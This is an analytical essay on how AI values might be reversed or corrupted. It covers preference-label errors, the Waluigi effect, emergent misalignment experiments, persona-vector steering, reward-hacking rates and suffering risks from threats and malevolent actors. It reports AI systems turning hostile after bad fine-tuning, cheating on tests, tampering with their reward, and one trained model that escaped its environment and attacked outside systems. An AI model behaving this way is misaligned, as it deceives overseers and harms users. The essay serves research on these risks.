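| Share of labels reversed | Observed rate when the true rate is 90% | Observed rate when the true rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 60% |
| 20% | 74% | 56% |
| 40% | 58% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 42% | 48% |
| 100% | 10% | 40% |

Random labelling errors pull every measured preference towards 50 per cent but reverse none of them unless more than half the labels are wrong. Below that point, more data can make up for the errors. If a fraction ε of the labels is reversed, the gap from 50 per cent is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so detecting a slight preference takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. That is roughly 3 times as many with 20 per cent of labels reversed, and 25 times as many with 40 per cent.

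The planner problem returns if the learner doesn't know how reliable the labels are. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) learn the preferences together with a weight for each label, between 0 and 1, for the chance that it reports the true preference. If you reverse every label and replace each weight w with 1 − w, the formula they minimise doesn't change. They break the tie by first training the model as if every label were right. This works if the preferences the model first learns are roughly right. If most labels were wrong, those preferences would probably be reversed, and the method would then treat the correct labels as mistakes.

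### Experiments with reversed labels

Several teams have reversed labels on purpose and trained language models on them. Most used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Luo and colleagues compared models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) also used win rate, with Google's PaLM 2-L as the opponent. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports preference accuracy, how often a model favours the answer people preferred. The table shows the results for ordinary DPO.

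| Experiment | Measure | Fewest reversed labels | Most reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Win rate | 50.0% (none reversed) | 34.5% (30% reversed) |
| *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* | Preference accuracy | 63.6% (none reversed) | 55.2% (40% reversed) |
| *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* | Win rate against PaLM 2-L | 63.6% (10% reversed) | 61.5% (30% reversed) |

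The measures and models differ, so the rows don't show which method is most robust. The damage ranges from about 2 percentage points to more than 15. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that every method it tested also got worse as the share of reversed safety labels rose to 30 per cent, and that ordinary DPO was highly sensitive to them. Methods designed for noisy labels can avoid much of the loss. Luo and colleagues' methods stayed near a 54 per cent win rate throughout.

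In all these experiments, errors made the models worse without clearly reversing what they had learned. This is to be expected, since none of them reversed more than 40 per cent of the labels. Even at 40 per cent, the model in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* agreed with people more often than not.

Real data also contain many accidental errors. *RLTHF* (2025) describes an experiment on two public collections of human comparisons, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries. Researchers reversed the labels that a trained model disagreed with, which were 25 per cent of the first collection and 20 per cent of the second. Models trained on the altered labels improved more than models trained on the originals, which suggests that the changes fixed more errors than they introduced. If so, more than an eighth of the original labels for chatbot answers were wrong, which is a lot but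 far below half.

### Errors that follow a pattern

An error rate far below half is reassuring only if the errors are spread evenly across comparisons. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Human Preferences Flip* that they usually aren't, because raters make more mistakes on answers that are harder to judge, such as long or confusing ones. The paper's model therefore gives each comparison its own error rate.

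Suppose 95 per cent of comparisons have an error rate of 5 per cent. In the other 5 per cent, one answer is false but sounds better than the true one, and the error rate is 80 per cent. Overall, fewer than 9 per cent of the labels are wrong. If those errors were spread evenly, a true 90 per cent preference for the better answer would appear in the labels as about 83 per cent. But where the false answer is more persuasive, it appears as 26 per cent, so the model learns to rank the false answer higher, and more labels of the same kind would only make it more confident.

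In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) explains such errors by the limited attention that raters give to each comparison. The log-odds of choosing an answer (the logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) are

η + βΔ

Here Δ is how much better one answer really is than the other, β is how much the rater attends to that difference, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for confident prose. If Δ is 1, β is 0.5 and η is −1, raters choose the better answer only 38 per cent of the time. Xing proves that if the defaults can take any value, every set of rewards fits the data, including the exact opposite of the true one. The majority prefers the better answer in every comparison if there are no defaults.

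Even then, uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. In one version of Xing's example, people prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent of the time, and B to C 88 per cent of the time, because the flaws in C are easiest to see next to B. The majority is correct in every comparison. But a standard reward model gives each answer a single score, and the large margin of B over C pushes B's score above A's. The model swaps the two best answers but still puts C last, which is a much smaller mistake than a reversal.

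A learner also needs more labels to get the sign right when people pay less attention. By Xing's formula, it needs at least 4 labels to tell which answer is better with 95 per cent reliability when βΔ is 1, and at least 325 if attention falls to a tenth of that level. Xing also found that no single set of scores could fully explain 15,001 human votes between pairs of chatbots, though the misfit was small and could have causes other than attention.

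Wrong labels would reverse all of a model's values at once only if something affected every comparison in the same way. Software that recorded the rejected answer as the chosen one would do this, but that is a sign flip like the GPT-2 bug, and simple tests can catch it. Those tests are less likely to catch a mistake that the raters share, such as preferring a miserable mind that claims to be happy over a contented one that says nothing.

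## Does training a language model make the opposite of good behaviour easy to reach?

Before developers train a language model to behave well, it learns to predict human writing, which is full of liars, bullies and murderers. Predicting what such people say next requires some ability to imitate them. A later mistake in training may therefore only need to bring out a character the model can already play, rather than build bad values from nothing.

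### The Waluigi effect

The Waluigi effect, an argument from 2023, extends the closeness argument to these characters. It is named after Waluigi, the spiteful counterpart of the hero Luigi in Nintendo's video games. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* restates the claim that training a model to have a desirable property P makes it easier to get the exact opposite of P from the model.

Suppose a story introduces Bob, who tells everyone that he hates croissants. He may be sincere, or he may love croissants and be hiding it from a government that bans them. A language model continuing the story has no more evidence than a human reader, so it gives some probability to both possibilities. In the argument's terms, the sincere Bob is a luigi and the pretender is a waluigi. A chatbot that developers have trained to be polite and honest would similarly be a mixture of a character who really is polite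 and honest and one who is pretending.

Two of the reasons for expecting waluigis are about human writing. Stories with a hero usually have a villain with opposite traits, and a forum that bans a topic is probably one where people keep raising it. The third reason is description length. Describing a polite, honest, well-informed assistant takes many bits, but nearly all of them specify the traits, and reversing a trait takes only about one more. So

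K(waluigi | luigi) ≪ K(waluigi)

where ≪ means "is much less than". This has the same weakness as the closeness argument, since a short distance doesn't make a change likely. Supporters of the argument accept that a different quantity, which they call semiotic complexity, describes language models better:

S(X) = −log₂ P(X)

P(X) is the probability that the model gives to character X, so a character with a 1 in 1,000 chance has a semiotic complexity of about 10 bits. Because semiotic complexity is probability in another form, a character with low complexity is likely by definition. But the shortness of the instruction "reverse every trait" then no longer supports the conclusion that the opposite character is easy to reach. P(waluigi | luigi), the probability of the bad character given the good one, depends on how often seemingly good characters turn out to be bad in human writing, and on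 how later training changes the model's expectation.

According to a stronger version of the argument, good behaviour can't last. A villain can imitate a hero indefinitely, so no good answer shows that the model isn't playing a villain. But a single bad answer rules out the hero, because a hero would never act like a villain. A long enough conversation should therefore end with the model playing the villain permanently.

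### Is the villain a trap?

The stronger version does not account for the evidence that good answers provide. Suppose the hero always answers A, the villain answers A or B with equal probability, and the model starts with even odds between them. Each A halves the odds on the villain, so after ten A's they are 1 to 1,024. Before any answers, the chance that a B will ever appear is 50 per cent, the same as the chance that the character is a villain.

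The trap does exist if the model can see only the last few answers. With a memory of ten answers, the villain's probability never falls below 1 in 1,025, so a B will appear sooner or later. If the villain answers only B after revealing himself, the model never returns to the hero. But with a memory of 100 answers, the villain's minimum probability is about 1 in 10³⁰. Human writing also contains gruff characters who turn out to be kind, so a rude answer doesn't rule out a hero.

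Similar arithmetic applies to training on good behaviour. A villain who gives a bad answer once in 100 times has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of giving 1,000 good answers in a row, so 1,000 good answers in a model's training data are strong evidence against him. Only a villain who never gives a bad answer during training is unaffected by this evidence.

*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* also questions whether a property has an exact opposite. The opposite of a Christian preacher might be a Satanist, an atheist or a scientist. The opposite of a therapist might be a client, or someone who secretly attacks your mental health. A chatbot that answers every question with the same meaningless phrase has no obvious opposite. A waluigi is whatever people tend to think of as the opposite, unlike −V, which is defined with mathematical precision.

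Another objection is that training a model to have a simple trait like kindness shouldn't make the opposite any easier to reach, because the model has already learned what "unkind" means from a large amount of human writing. The effect would have to be limited to elaborate characters that take a lot of training to specify. Even if training made a villainous version of such a character more likely, it wouldn't necessarily make the villain more competent.

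In 2023 the main evidence was anecdotal. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had adopted an alter ego called Sydney, which declared its love for users and threatened blackmail. Users had also found prompts that made ChatGPT play a rule-breaking character called DAN ("Do Anything Now"). But these cases don't show whether training had created the bad characters or merely failed to remove them. Finding out would require comparing models with and without training in good behaviour.

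### Bad code, bad advice and hostile answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it hostile in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's chatbot model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code.

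Two of their control groups suggest why. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the effect did not appear in models fine-tuned on secure code, or in models fine-tuned on insecure code provided for a harmless educational purpose. Code with the same kind of flaws had different effects depending on what it implied about the person who wrote it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each. They fine-tuned models on each kind of answer and then asked them 44 unrelated questions. Another model counted the responses that showed an intention to harm or control people or that promoted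 illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong advice in any of the eight fields made GPT-4o broadly hostile, while training on correct advice did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. When asked how to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

They also tried other kinds of training.

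| What the model learned from | Result on the unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code or wrong advice, written by a model | Broadly hostile |
| Rewards for giving wrong answers | Broadly hostile |
| Code that cheats on its tests | No hostile answers, but more deception and sabotage of oversight in other tests |
| Flawed code and poor answers written by people | Under 1% hostile, as long as the model remained coherent |

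Judging by the last row, errors in training data seem to be more dangerous when they look deliberate, which matters for the probability of accidents. The datasets that produced broad hostility consisted of answers that someone had told a model to get wrong. Training on ordinary human mistakes, including 6,000 vulnerable functions from real software, had little or no such effect.

Even strongly affected models are hostile only some of the time. Wang and colleagues cite a result by Turner and colleagues in which 40 per cent of a 14-billion-parameter model's answers were hostile and 99 per cent were coherent. Roughly 59 per cent were therefore coherent and not hostile. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes evidence that the measured rate of hostility shifts substantially when different judges score the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate hostility from a general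 loss of ability.

Producing the effect took a lot of bad data. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in sets of 6,000, mild hostility appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong (1,500 examples) or 75 per cent of the code was insecure (4,500 examples). Smaller amounts may still be harmful, since other research has found that a much smaller share of poisoned data can change a model's behaviour.

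### A test of the Waluigi effect

If training in good behaviour makes the opposite easier to reach, a model with safety training should be easier to turn hostile than one without it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on the same bad data, one with safety training and one that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. They found that safety training made no meaningful difference.

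They repeated the comparison with reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A grader rewarded it for wrong answers. This time the version without safety training became substantially more hostile than the version with it, the reverse of what the Waluigi effect predicts. The test is imperfect because OpenAI had trained the unrestricted GPT-4o to answer every question, so it too had learned to play a cooperative character. A cleaner test would use a model trained only to predict text.

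Some of the results fit the idea that the model changes character. In its written reasoning, the original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT. The versions that were rewarded for wrong answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona", "AntiGPT" or DAN, the same character that users had asked ChatGPT to play in 2023.

But further training could reverse the bad characters. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the hostility of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1 per cent, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. Recovery looks much easier than corruption, though the numbers aren't directly comparable, since the model may have turned hostile long before it finished training on all 6,000 bad examples.

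*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports experiments in which a few good examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in the length of the answers. When the lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. If this holds generally, neither good nor bad behaviour is permanent, and a model's behaviour depends mostly on its most recent training.

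### Why the broad change is easier to learn

Changing a language model's character can be easier than teaching it one bad habit. Research on simplicity in neural networks suggests why, and a single artificial neuron can show the basic idea.

Take a neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. It answers yes if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

and no otherwise. There are four possible pairs of inputs, so there are 16 possible rules for answering them. Suppose we draw w₁, w₂ and b independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The neuron then always answers no 28 per cent of the time and always answers yes another 28 per cent of the time, although these are only two of the 16 rules. The rule "yes only if both inputs are 1" comes up 1.5 per cent of the time, and "yes if exactly one input is 1" never does. Before the neuron has learned anything, the simplest rules are already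 the most likely.

Each rule is also exactly as likely as its opposite, because changing the signs of w₁, w₂ and b reverses every answer, and the new values are as likely as the originals. V and −V are therefore equally probable for this untrained neuron, and only data can make one more likely than the other. A preference for simple functions can't by itself explain why a model would end up with the opposite of the behaviour rewarded in training.

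Description length can explain why an error spreads from one topic to others. "Give bad answers" is a simpler rule than "give bad answers about cars and good answers about everything else", because the second rule needs an exception. The broad rule is also easier for a language model to learn because the model has already learned to imitate people who give bad advice of every kind. *Follow the Gradient* summarises evidence that different fine-tuned models converge on a shared representation of general misalignment. According to that evidence, the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one, fits the training data better and has more influence on how the model predicts ordinary text.

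Wang and colleagues add an argument from reinforcement learning. Thousands of written answers contain enough information that a model trained on them might conceivably copy a hostile character from subtle clues. In reinforcement learning, the model receives only a number for each of its answers, which could hardly describe a new character in detail, yet o3-mini still became broadly hostile. They conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

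In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task, looking for a model that fitted the bad data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. They could also predict how misaligned a model's answer to a question would be after the bad training from its internal activity in response to that question beforehand. The bad data seem to trigger the misalignment, while the model's existing structure helps determine where it appears.

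Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of how this could work. Suppose a model initially gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the assistant is malicious in general, and 1 in a million that it is malicious only when writing code. Both kinds of assistant would write the same insecure code, so even 6,000 examples leave the odds at 1,000 to 1 in favour of general malice. But this picture predicts that the model will be hostile nearly all the time, and Turner and colleagues' model was hostile in only 40 per cent of its answers. Fine-tuning seems to push a model towards a bad character without making it adopt that character consistently.

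### A direction from good to bad

Researchers can partly see this push inside the model. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and a direction is a particular pattern of increases and decreases in those numbers. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to find the direction for a character trait. The researchers prompt a model to give evil answers and then answers that aren't evil, record its activations in each case, and subtract one from the other. If the result is d and the activations at some point in the model are h, they can then replace h with

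h + αd

and see what happens. When α is positive, the model starts to talk about unethical acts. When α is negative, a model that has picked up the trait shows less of it. They did the same for sycophancy (insincere flattery) and for making up facts, using two small open models.

Training on wrong answers to maths problems made the models more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to invent facts. Before training, the researchers could predict which datasets would have such effects by measuring how strongly the data activated the direction for each trait.

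For this one trait, good and bad behaviour can differ by a sign. Anthropic subtracted the evil direction from a finished model, which improved its behaviour but made it less capable. Software that does this contains a minus sign, and a programmer who left it out would make the model behave worse. A short conversation with the model would probably reveal the mistake.

At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They started with 2.1 million features, selected the about 1,000 whose activity had risen most in the hostile models, and tested which ones affected behaviour. The feature that affected behaviour most was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm, including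 one for sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense.

Adding the toxic persona feature made ordinary GPT-4o hostile, and subtracting it suppressed hostility in the fine-tuned models. An increase in the feature's activity also distinguished every hostile model from every harmless one in the main comparison. The increase was already substantial when only 5 per cent of the training data were bad, although the model still gave no hostile answers. A developer monitoring this feature could have had warning of hostility before an ordinary test found any.

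Other evidence also points to a small number of shared directions. Turner and colleagues could produce the effect with a rank-1 adapter, which changes one of the model's weight matrices, W, to

W + baᵀ

The added part responds to a single direction, a, and can push the activations only along a single direction, b. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared separately fine-tuned models and ranked their attention heads, the parts that move information from one word to another. Three of the top five locations were the same in every model. *An Emergent Mirage*, however, finds only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature.

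These results conflict with the assumption that errors are independent, which made a reversal so improbable in the model with 100 values. Suppose each bad example pushes the weights a small distance, and the part of the push from good towards bad is a twentieth as large as the random part at right angles to it. The part towards bad is the same for every example, so its total grows in proportion to the number of examples, n. The random parts mostly cancel, so their total grows in proportion to √n. After 6,000 examples, the total push towards bad is √6,000/20, or about 3.9, times as large as the total random push.

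If the shared part is then twice as long as the original list of weights, the AI picks a world that scores −0.89. Independent noise of the same total size would have given a score of about 0.44. So a weak bias shared by many examples can do far more harm than a strong one that varies between examples.

This calculation assumes that the shared direction runs exactly opposite to everything people value, but the real directions don't. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features caused factual errors. Models trained on insecure code tended to mention control over people or violations of privacy, while those trained on bad advice tended to give harmful advice. No model's pattern of bad behaviour matched that of any single feature.

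### From hostile answers to hell

A hostile character is still far from −V. When asked for money, the model that suggested robbing a bank still offered ways to get it. Its honesty and respect for the law were gone, but its helpfulness wasn't reversed. A minimiser of V would have looked for ways to make the user poorer and more miserable. Fictional villains are usually far from −V too. They want wealth, power or revenge, and an evil twin often differs from the original in only one important respect. Wang and colleagues describe the model they steered with the toxic persona feature as comically evil.

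Filling the universe with suffering would also take a long and consistent effort. If a plan needed 20 hostile steps in a row, and a model was hostile 40 per cent of the time, the chance of completing it would be about 1 in 90 million if the steps were independent. The real chance would be higher, because a model that has begun to speak as a villain has those words in its input and tends to continue in the same style. The tests graded separate answers to short questions, so they don't show how long such a character would last or whether it would pursue a goal across many tasks.

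A dangerous error may also be much narrower than a change of character. Before any bad fine-tuning, OpenAI's unrestricted version of GPT-4o gave hostile answers 7 per cent of the time. About half of these recommended suicide to people who had asked for help with an ordinary problem. Nobody had intended this, and fine-tuning on harmless human data made hostile answers up to three times as common. The model showed no general hostility, so a test without such questions could have missed the problem.

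Still, these experiments are the best evidence that malice is a more likely error in a language model than its description length alone would suggest. Human writing includes cruelty for its own sake, and a model can represent it as readily as it represents kindness, whereas the goal of an AI that makes paperclips doesn't include the concept of cruelty. If a very powerful system acquired even a mild but lasting taste for cruelty, the result could be a hell, though far from the worst possible world. Nobody has shown that fine-tuning can produce a lasting goal of this kind, and a few good examples easily changed the behaviour of the models in these experiments, which suggests that they didn't have one.

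### Cheating is much more common

The hostile models in these experiments mostly came from data that researchers had deliberately made bad. Released models often cheat without such data. This behaviour, called reward hacking, means getting a high score on a task without doing what the task was for, such as rewriting a program's tests so that faulty code passes. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls this cheating, "without necessarily implying deceptive intent".

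In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of such behaviour. It compares how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The last column below shows the chance that an agent would cheat at least once in 20 opportunities, assuming that the opportunities are independent and the probability of cheating is the same in each.

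| Model | Cheating rate | At least once in 20 opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 57% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% | over 99.9% |

In a report quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan argues that the rate of cheating should be "very close to 0%" because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. It also argues that models often learn to cheat in training, when passing a check earns a reward whether or not the model has done the task.

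In OpenAI's 2025 experiments, a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80 per cent of programming tasks became more deceptive, but even it did not become generally hostile.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, studied the same problem on a much larger scale at Anthropic. They took a model of the same class as Claude Opus and trained it in 80 real training environments where they knew it could cheat. In later simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked outside computer systems to steal the answers to a test, even after describing those systems as real. It also tampered with its own reward and gave dangerous advice when a grader would score it highly for doing so. The version they started from made no unauthorised attacks.

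The trained model appeared aligned where there was no obvious grader, or where no misbehaviour would earn a high score. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain rewards beyond the current task. An AI with the goal −V would have had reason to do harm in those situations too. This model did harm when harm raised its score, much as optimisers of bad proxies do. What it would do with great power therefore depends on which actions raise its score, and in particular on whether causing suffering does.

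It was also harder to detect than a model with a hostile character. That kind of hostility shows in a model's answers to simple questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Qi and colleagues report that ordinary tests of their model's behaviour gave very little sign that anything was wrong.

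## Which causes of suffering are not random errors?

Random errors seldom lead to hell, because most damaged goals lead to other outcomes. This is much less reassuring if some people or AI systems have a reason to create hell.

### The small-target argument

In 2023 a forum post called *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* asked why so few people in AI safety give priority to preventing vast suffering. One commenter answered that extremely bad and extremely good outcomes are both a tiny fraction of what randomly chosen goals would lead to, but that powerful agents are trying to reach only the good ones. Another commenter also thought suffering was a narrow target and saw no realistic reason for an AI to want it.

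The post argues that preventing hell should be easier than giving an AI human values, just as it is much easier at a shooting range to avoid killing the people next to you than to hit the centre of the target. But the comparison only works if nobody at the range wants to shoot the bystanders.

Let a be the chance that someone capable tries to create a hell, s the chance that such an attempt succeeds, and r the chance that a hell comes about by accident if nobody tries. Then

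P(hell) ≈ (1 − a)r + as

Suppose r is one in a billion, a is 1 in 1,000 and s is 1 in 10. The total is about 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of it comes from deliberate attempts, so making accidents a thousand times rarer would hardly change the total.

### Reversing a goal on purpose

In the example of a goal stored in 101 bits, a random single-bit error has a 1 in 101 chance of hitting the sign bit, but a saboteur who knows which bit it is can flip it every time. The short distance from V to −V is therefore weak evidence about how likely an accident is to turn one into the other, but it does mean that someone who already has V and wants −V would have to change very little.

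For example, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues deliberately reversed their drug-discovery software to test a thought experiment about misuse on a computer. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), they trace the idea to a security conference organised by Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The software normally penalised molecules that it predicted to be toxic. When they changed that penalty to a reward, it proposed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules.

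*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for finding cancer drugs, says the redirection took "little more than a change in sign". It also points out that nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so the case does not show how toxic they were.

The hard part was building an accurate model of toxicity, which people who wanted safe medicines had already done. Similarly, people who succeeded in writing down V would have done most of the work for anyone who wanted −V. That person would still need to control a very powerful AI and avoid being stopped, just as someone with a list of toxic molecules would still need to turn them into a weapon.

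### Threats

An agent can have a reason to create suffering even if it has no interest in suffering. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wants metal that belongs to an AI with good values. It could threaten to create a hell, because that is the outcome the other AI ranks lowest. The more accurately it knows the other AI's values, the better it can choose the threat.

In the 2023 discussion, one participant objected that nobody can blackmail a paperclip maximiser by threatening to simulate torture, because it cares only about paperclips, not suffering. The post's author agreed, but thought that even OpenAI's GPT-4 sounded "pretty aligned" and that this appearance alone could attract threats. So the danger of such threats may grow as developers get better at giving AI human values.

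Whether threats lead to suffering depends on how often the target gives in. Suppose the threatener gains 9 units if the target gives in and spends 1 unit carrying out the threat if it refuses. Suppose also that it always carries out its threats, to keep them credible. If q is the chance that the target gives in, the threatener's expected profit is

9q − (1 − q) = 10q − 1

The threat pays only if q is above 10 per cent.

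| Chance that the target gives in | Expected profit | Does the threatener make the threat? | Chance that it carries the threat out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | No | 0% |
| 5% | −0.5 | No | 0% |
| 20% | 1 | Yes | 80% |
| 50% | 4 | Yes | 50% |
| 90% | 8 | Yes | 10% |
| 100% | 9 | Yes | 0% |

The risk of suffering is greatest when a target usually refuses threats but gives in often enough to make them worthwhile. A target that never gives in faces no threats, and one that always gives in loses its metal but avoids the suffering.

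Another participant expected an AI with good values to adopt a policy of never giving in, so that nobody would gain by threatening it. In the model, this works only if the threatener believes the policy. A threatener that wrongly estimates q at 20 per cent makes the threat, is refused and carries it out. The post's author replied to similar optimism that groups of intelligent people have made disastrous decisions after long deliberation, because they mistook a real threat for a bluff or because their own bluff got out of control. Such mistakes would be rarer if the parties knew more about each other's policies, and threats would be harder to choose if AIs were designed to conceal what they most want to avoid.

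### Conflict between AI systems

Fighting usually destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. Suppose two AIs dispute 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 20. If each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, each expects 40 units from a war. Any split of the original 100 that gives each more than 40 is better for both than fighting.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* discusses five reasons why people fight anyway:

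- one side overestimates its chances
- both sides want something that they refuse to divide
- the leaders who choose war don't bear its costs
- each side hides its true strength or bluffs about its resolve
- neither side can trust the other to keep a promise.

Most of these could apply to AI systems. If both AIs in the example believe they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 56 units, and no division of the 100 units can give both of them that much.

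The 2023 post proposes looking for tools that would let AIs trade when they don't trust each other, such as escrow, in which a neutral party holds the goods until both sides have delivered. Any fairly rational AI would want to use them. One participant asked why AIs wouldn't invent such tools themselves. Another replied that some rational AIs would still end up in conflict by default, so it matters which kind people build. Even AIs that want a deal may disagree about how to reach one, because different bargaining methods favour different sides.

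A war between a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would mostly waste raw materials. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that conflict does much more damage when at least one of the AIs is close to doing what its developers intended, because otherwise the AIs would ignore what people want whether or not they fought. The three work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how AI could cause vast suffering.

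The evidence about how often AIs would fight is indirect. Pairs of democracies are much less likely to fight each other than other pairs of states, even after researchers allow for other explanations, which suggests that the right institutions can prevent many wars. Nobody knows whether AI systems would have comparable institutions. The number of powerful AIs also matters, because each additional one could refuse to cooperate. According to the 2023 post, an AI with 1 per cent of the others' power could be enough to spoil cooperation.

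### Cruel people in control

An AI that does exactly what its operator wants could create a hell if the operator wanted one. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) examines this risk using four personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism is manipulating people for personal gain, narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, psychopathy is a lack of empathy and guilt, and sadism is taking pleasure in other people's pain. The traits tend to occur together. Mild forms are common, but few people would enjoy watching torture.

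Those few have sometimes ruled countries. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire. According to his minister Albert Speer, he watched the film of their deaths again and again. Althaus and Baumann suggest that people with these traits may be overrepresented among leaders, because the traits often come with an obsession with power and may help people gain it.

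Death has ended the rule of many dictators. But a sadistic dictator with an obedient superintelligent AI and a way to copy his mind into a computer might rule forever, with nobody able to restrain him. Making AI better at following instructions would make sign errors rarer, but it would also give this ruler a more reliable tool.

Cruel people could also make threats and wars more likely. One study that Althaus and Baumann cite found that people who scored higher on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy were more likely to use tactics at work such as threatening punishment. Such people may be hard to keep out of power, because most tests of these traits rely on interviews or questionnaires, in which an intelligent person can lie. Researchers have also studied psychopathy mostly in prisoners, who may differ from people who avoid getting caught.

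The historical evidence on malevolent leaders is hard to interpret. Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and political instability or extreme ideologies may explain atrocities better than personality does. Althaus and Baumann think personality still matters, especially in autocracies, and give Mikhail Gorbachev and Marcus Aurelius as examples of relatively benign rulers with great power. But they call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad risks such as war "fairly weak".

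If ordinary computers could run minds that suffer, a sadist could cause suffering on a large scale without ruling the world. One participant in the 2023 discussion expected sadists to torture digital minds for fun, most likely copies of human minds. This person thought the result could be many times worse than factory farming, because a computer could run many victims at once and at very high speed. The number of people with access would then matter more than what a typical person is like. If 1 person in 10,000 would do this, a random group of 100 people has about a 1 per cent chance of including such a person, and a random group of 100,000 is practically certain to include at least one.

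### Values that demand punishment

Some people want others to suffer because they think it is just. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 met the criteria for inclusion. One question was whether, if no hell exists, people should create one where evil people would suffer terribly forever.

The table gives the share of people who agreed with each idea, answered "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this.

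| Idea | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| People should create a hell if there isn't one | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that inflicts unbearable pain forever on those who deserve it | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

These numbers probably overstate how many people would really do it. The questions were abstract, the online samples weren't representative, and some people may have rushed to earn more per hour. Many respondents gave inconsistent answers, so respondents had to meet all the conditions to be counted. Translation could account for some of the differences between countries.

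Still, people with such views want a world that seems just to them, not −V, and the torment of the guilty is part of that world. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, wrote that the blessed in heaven are allowed to see the sufferings of the damned so that their own happiness will be more delightful. An AI could learn values like these without error and build a world that is a heaven for some people and a hell for others.

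Suppose 1 per cent of a very large future population lived in permanent agony and the rest lived well. Sotala and Gloor call this an "astronomical suffering outcome" if it involves more suffering than has ever occurred on Earth. They distinguish it from a "net suffering outcome", in which mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones. Whether the world with 1 per cent in agony would be worse than everyone dying depends on how much weight someone gives to extreme suffering.

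Fanaticism makes such punishment more likely, because fanatics tend to think that more people deserve to suffer, and for longer. In the survey, support for creating a hell correlated with several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37) and with sadism (0.25). These correlations are modest, so many supporters probably weren't especially fanatical or sadistic.

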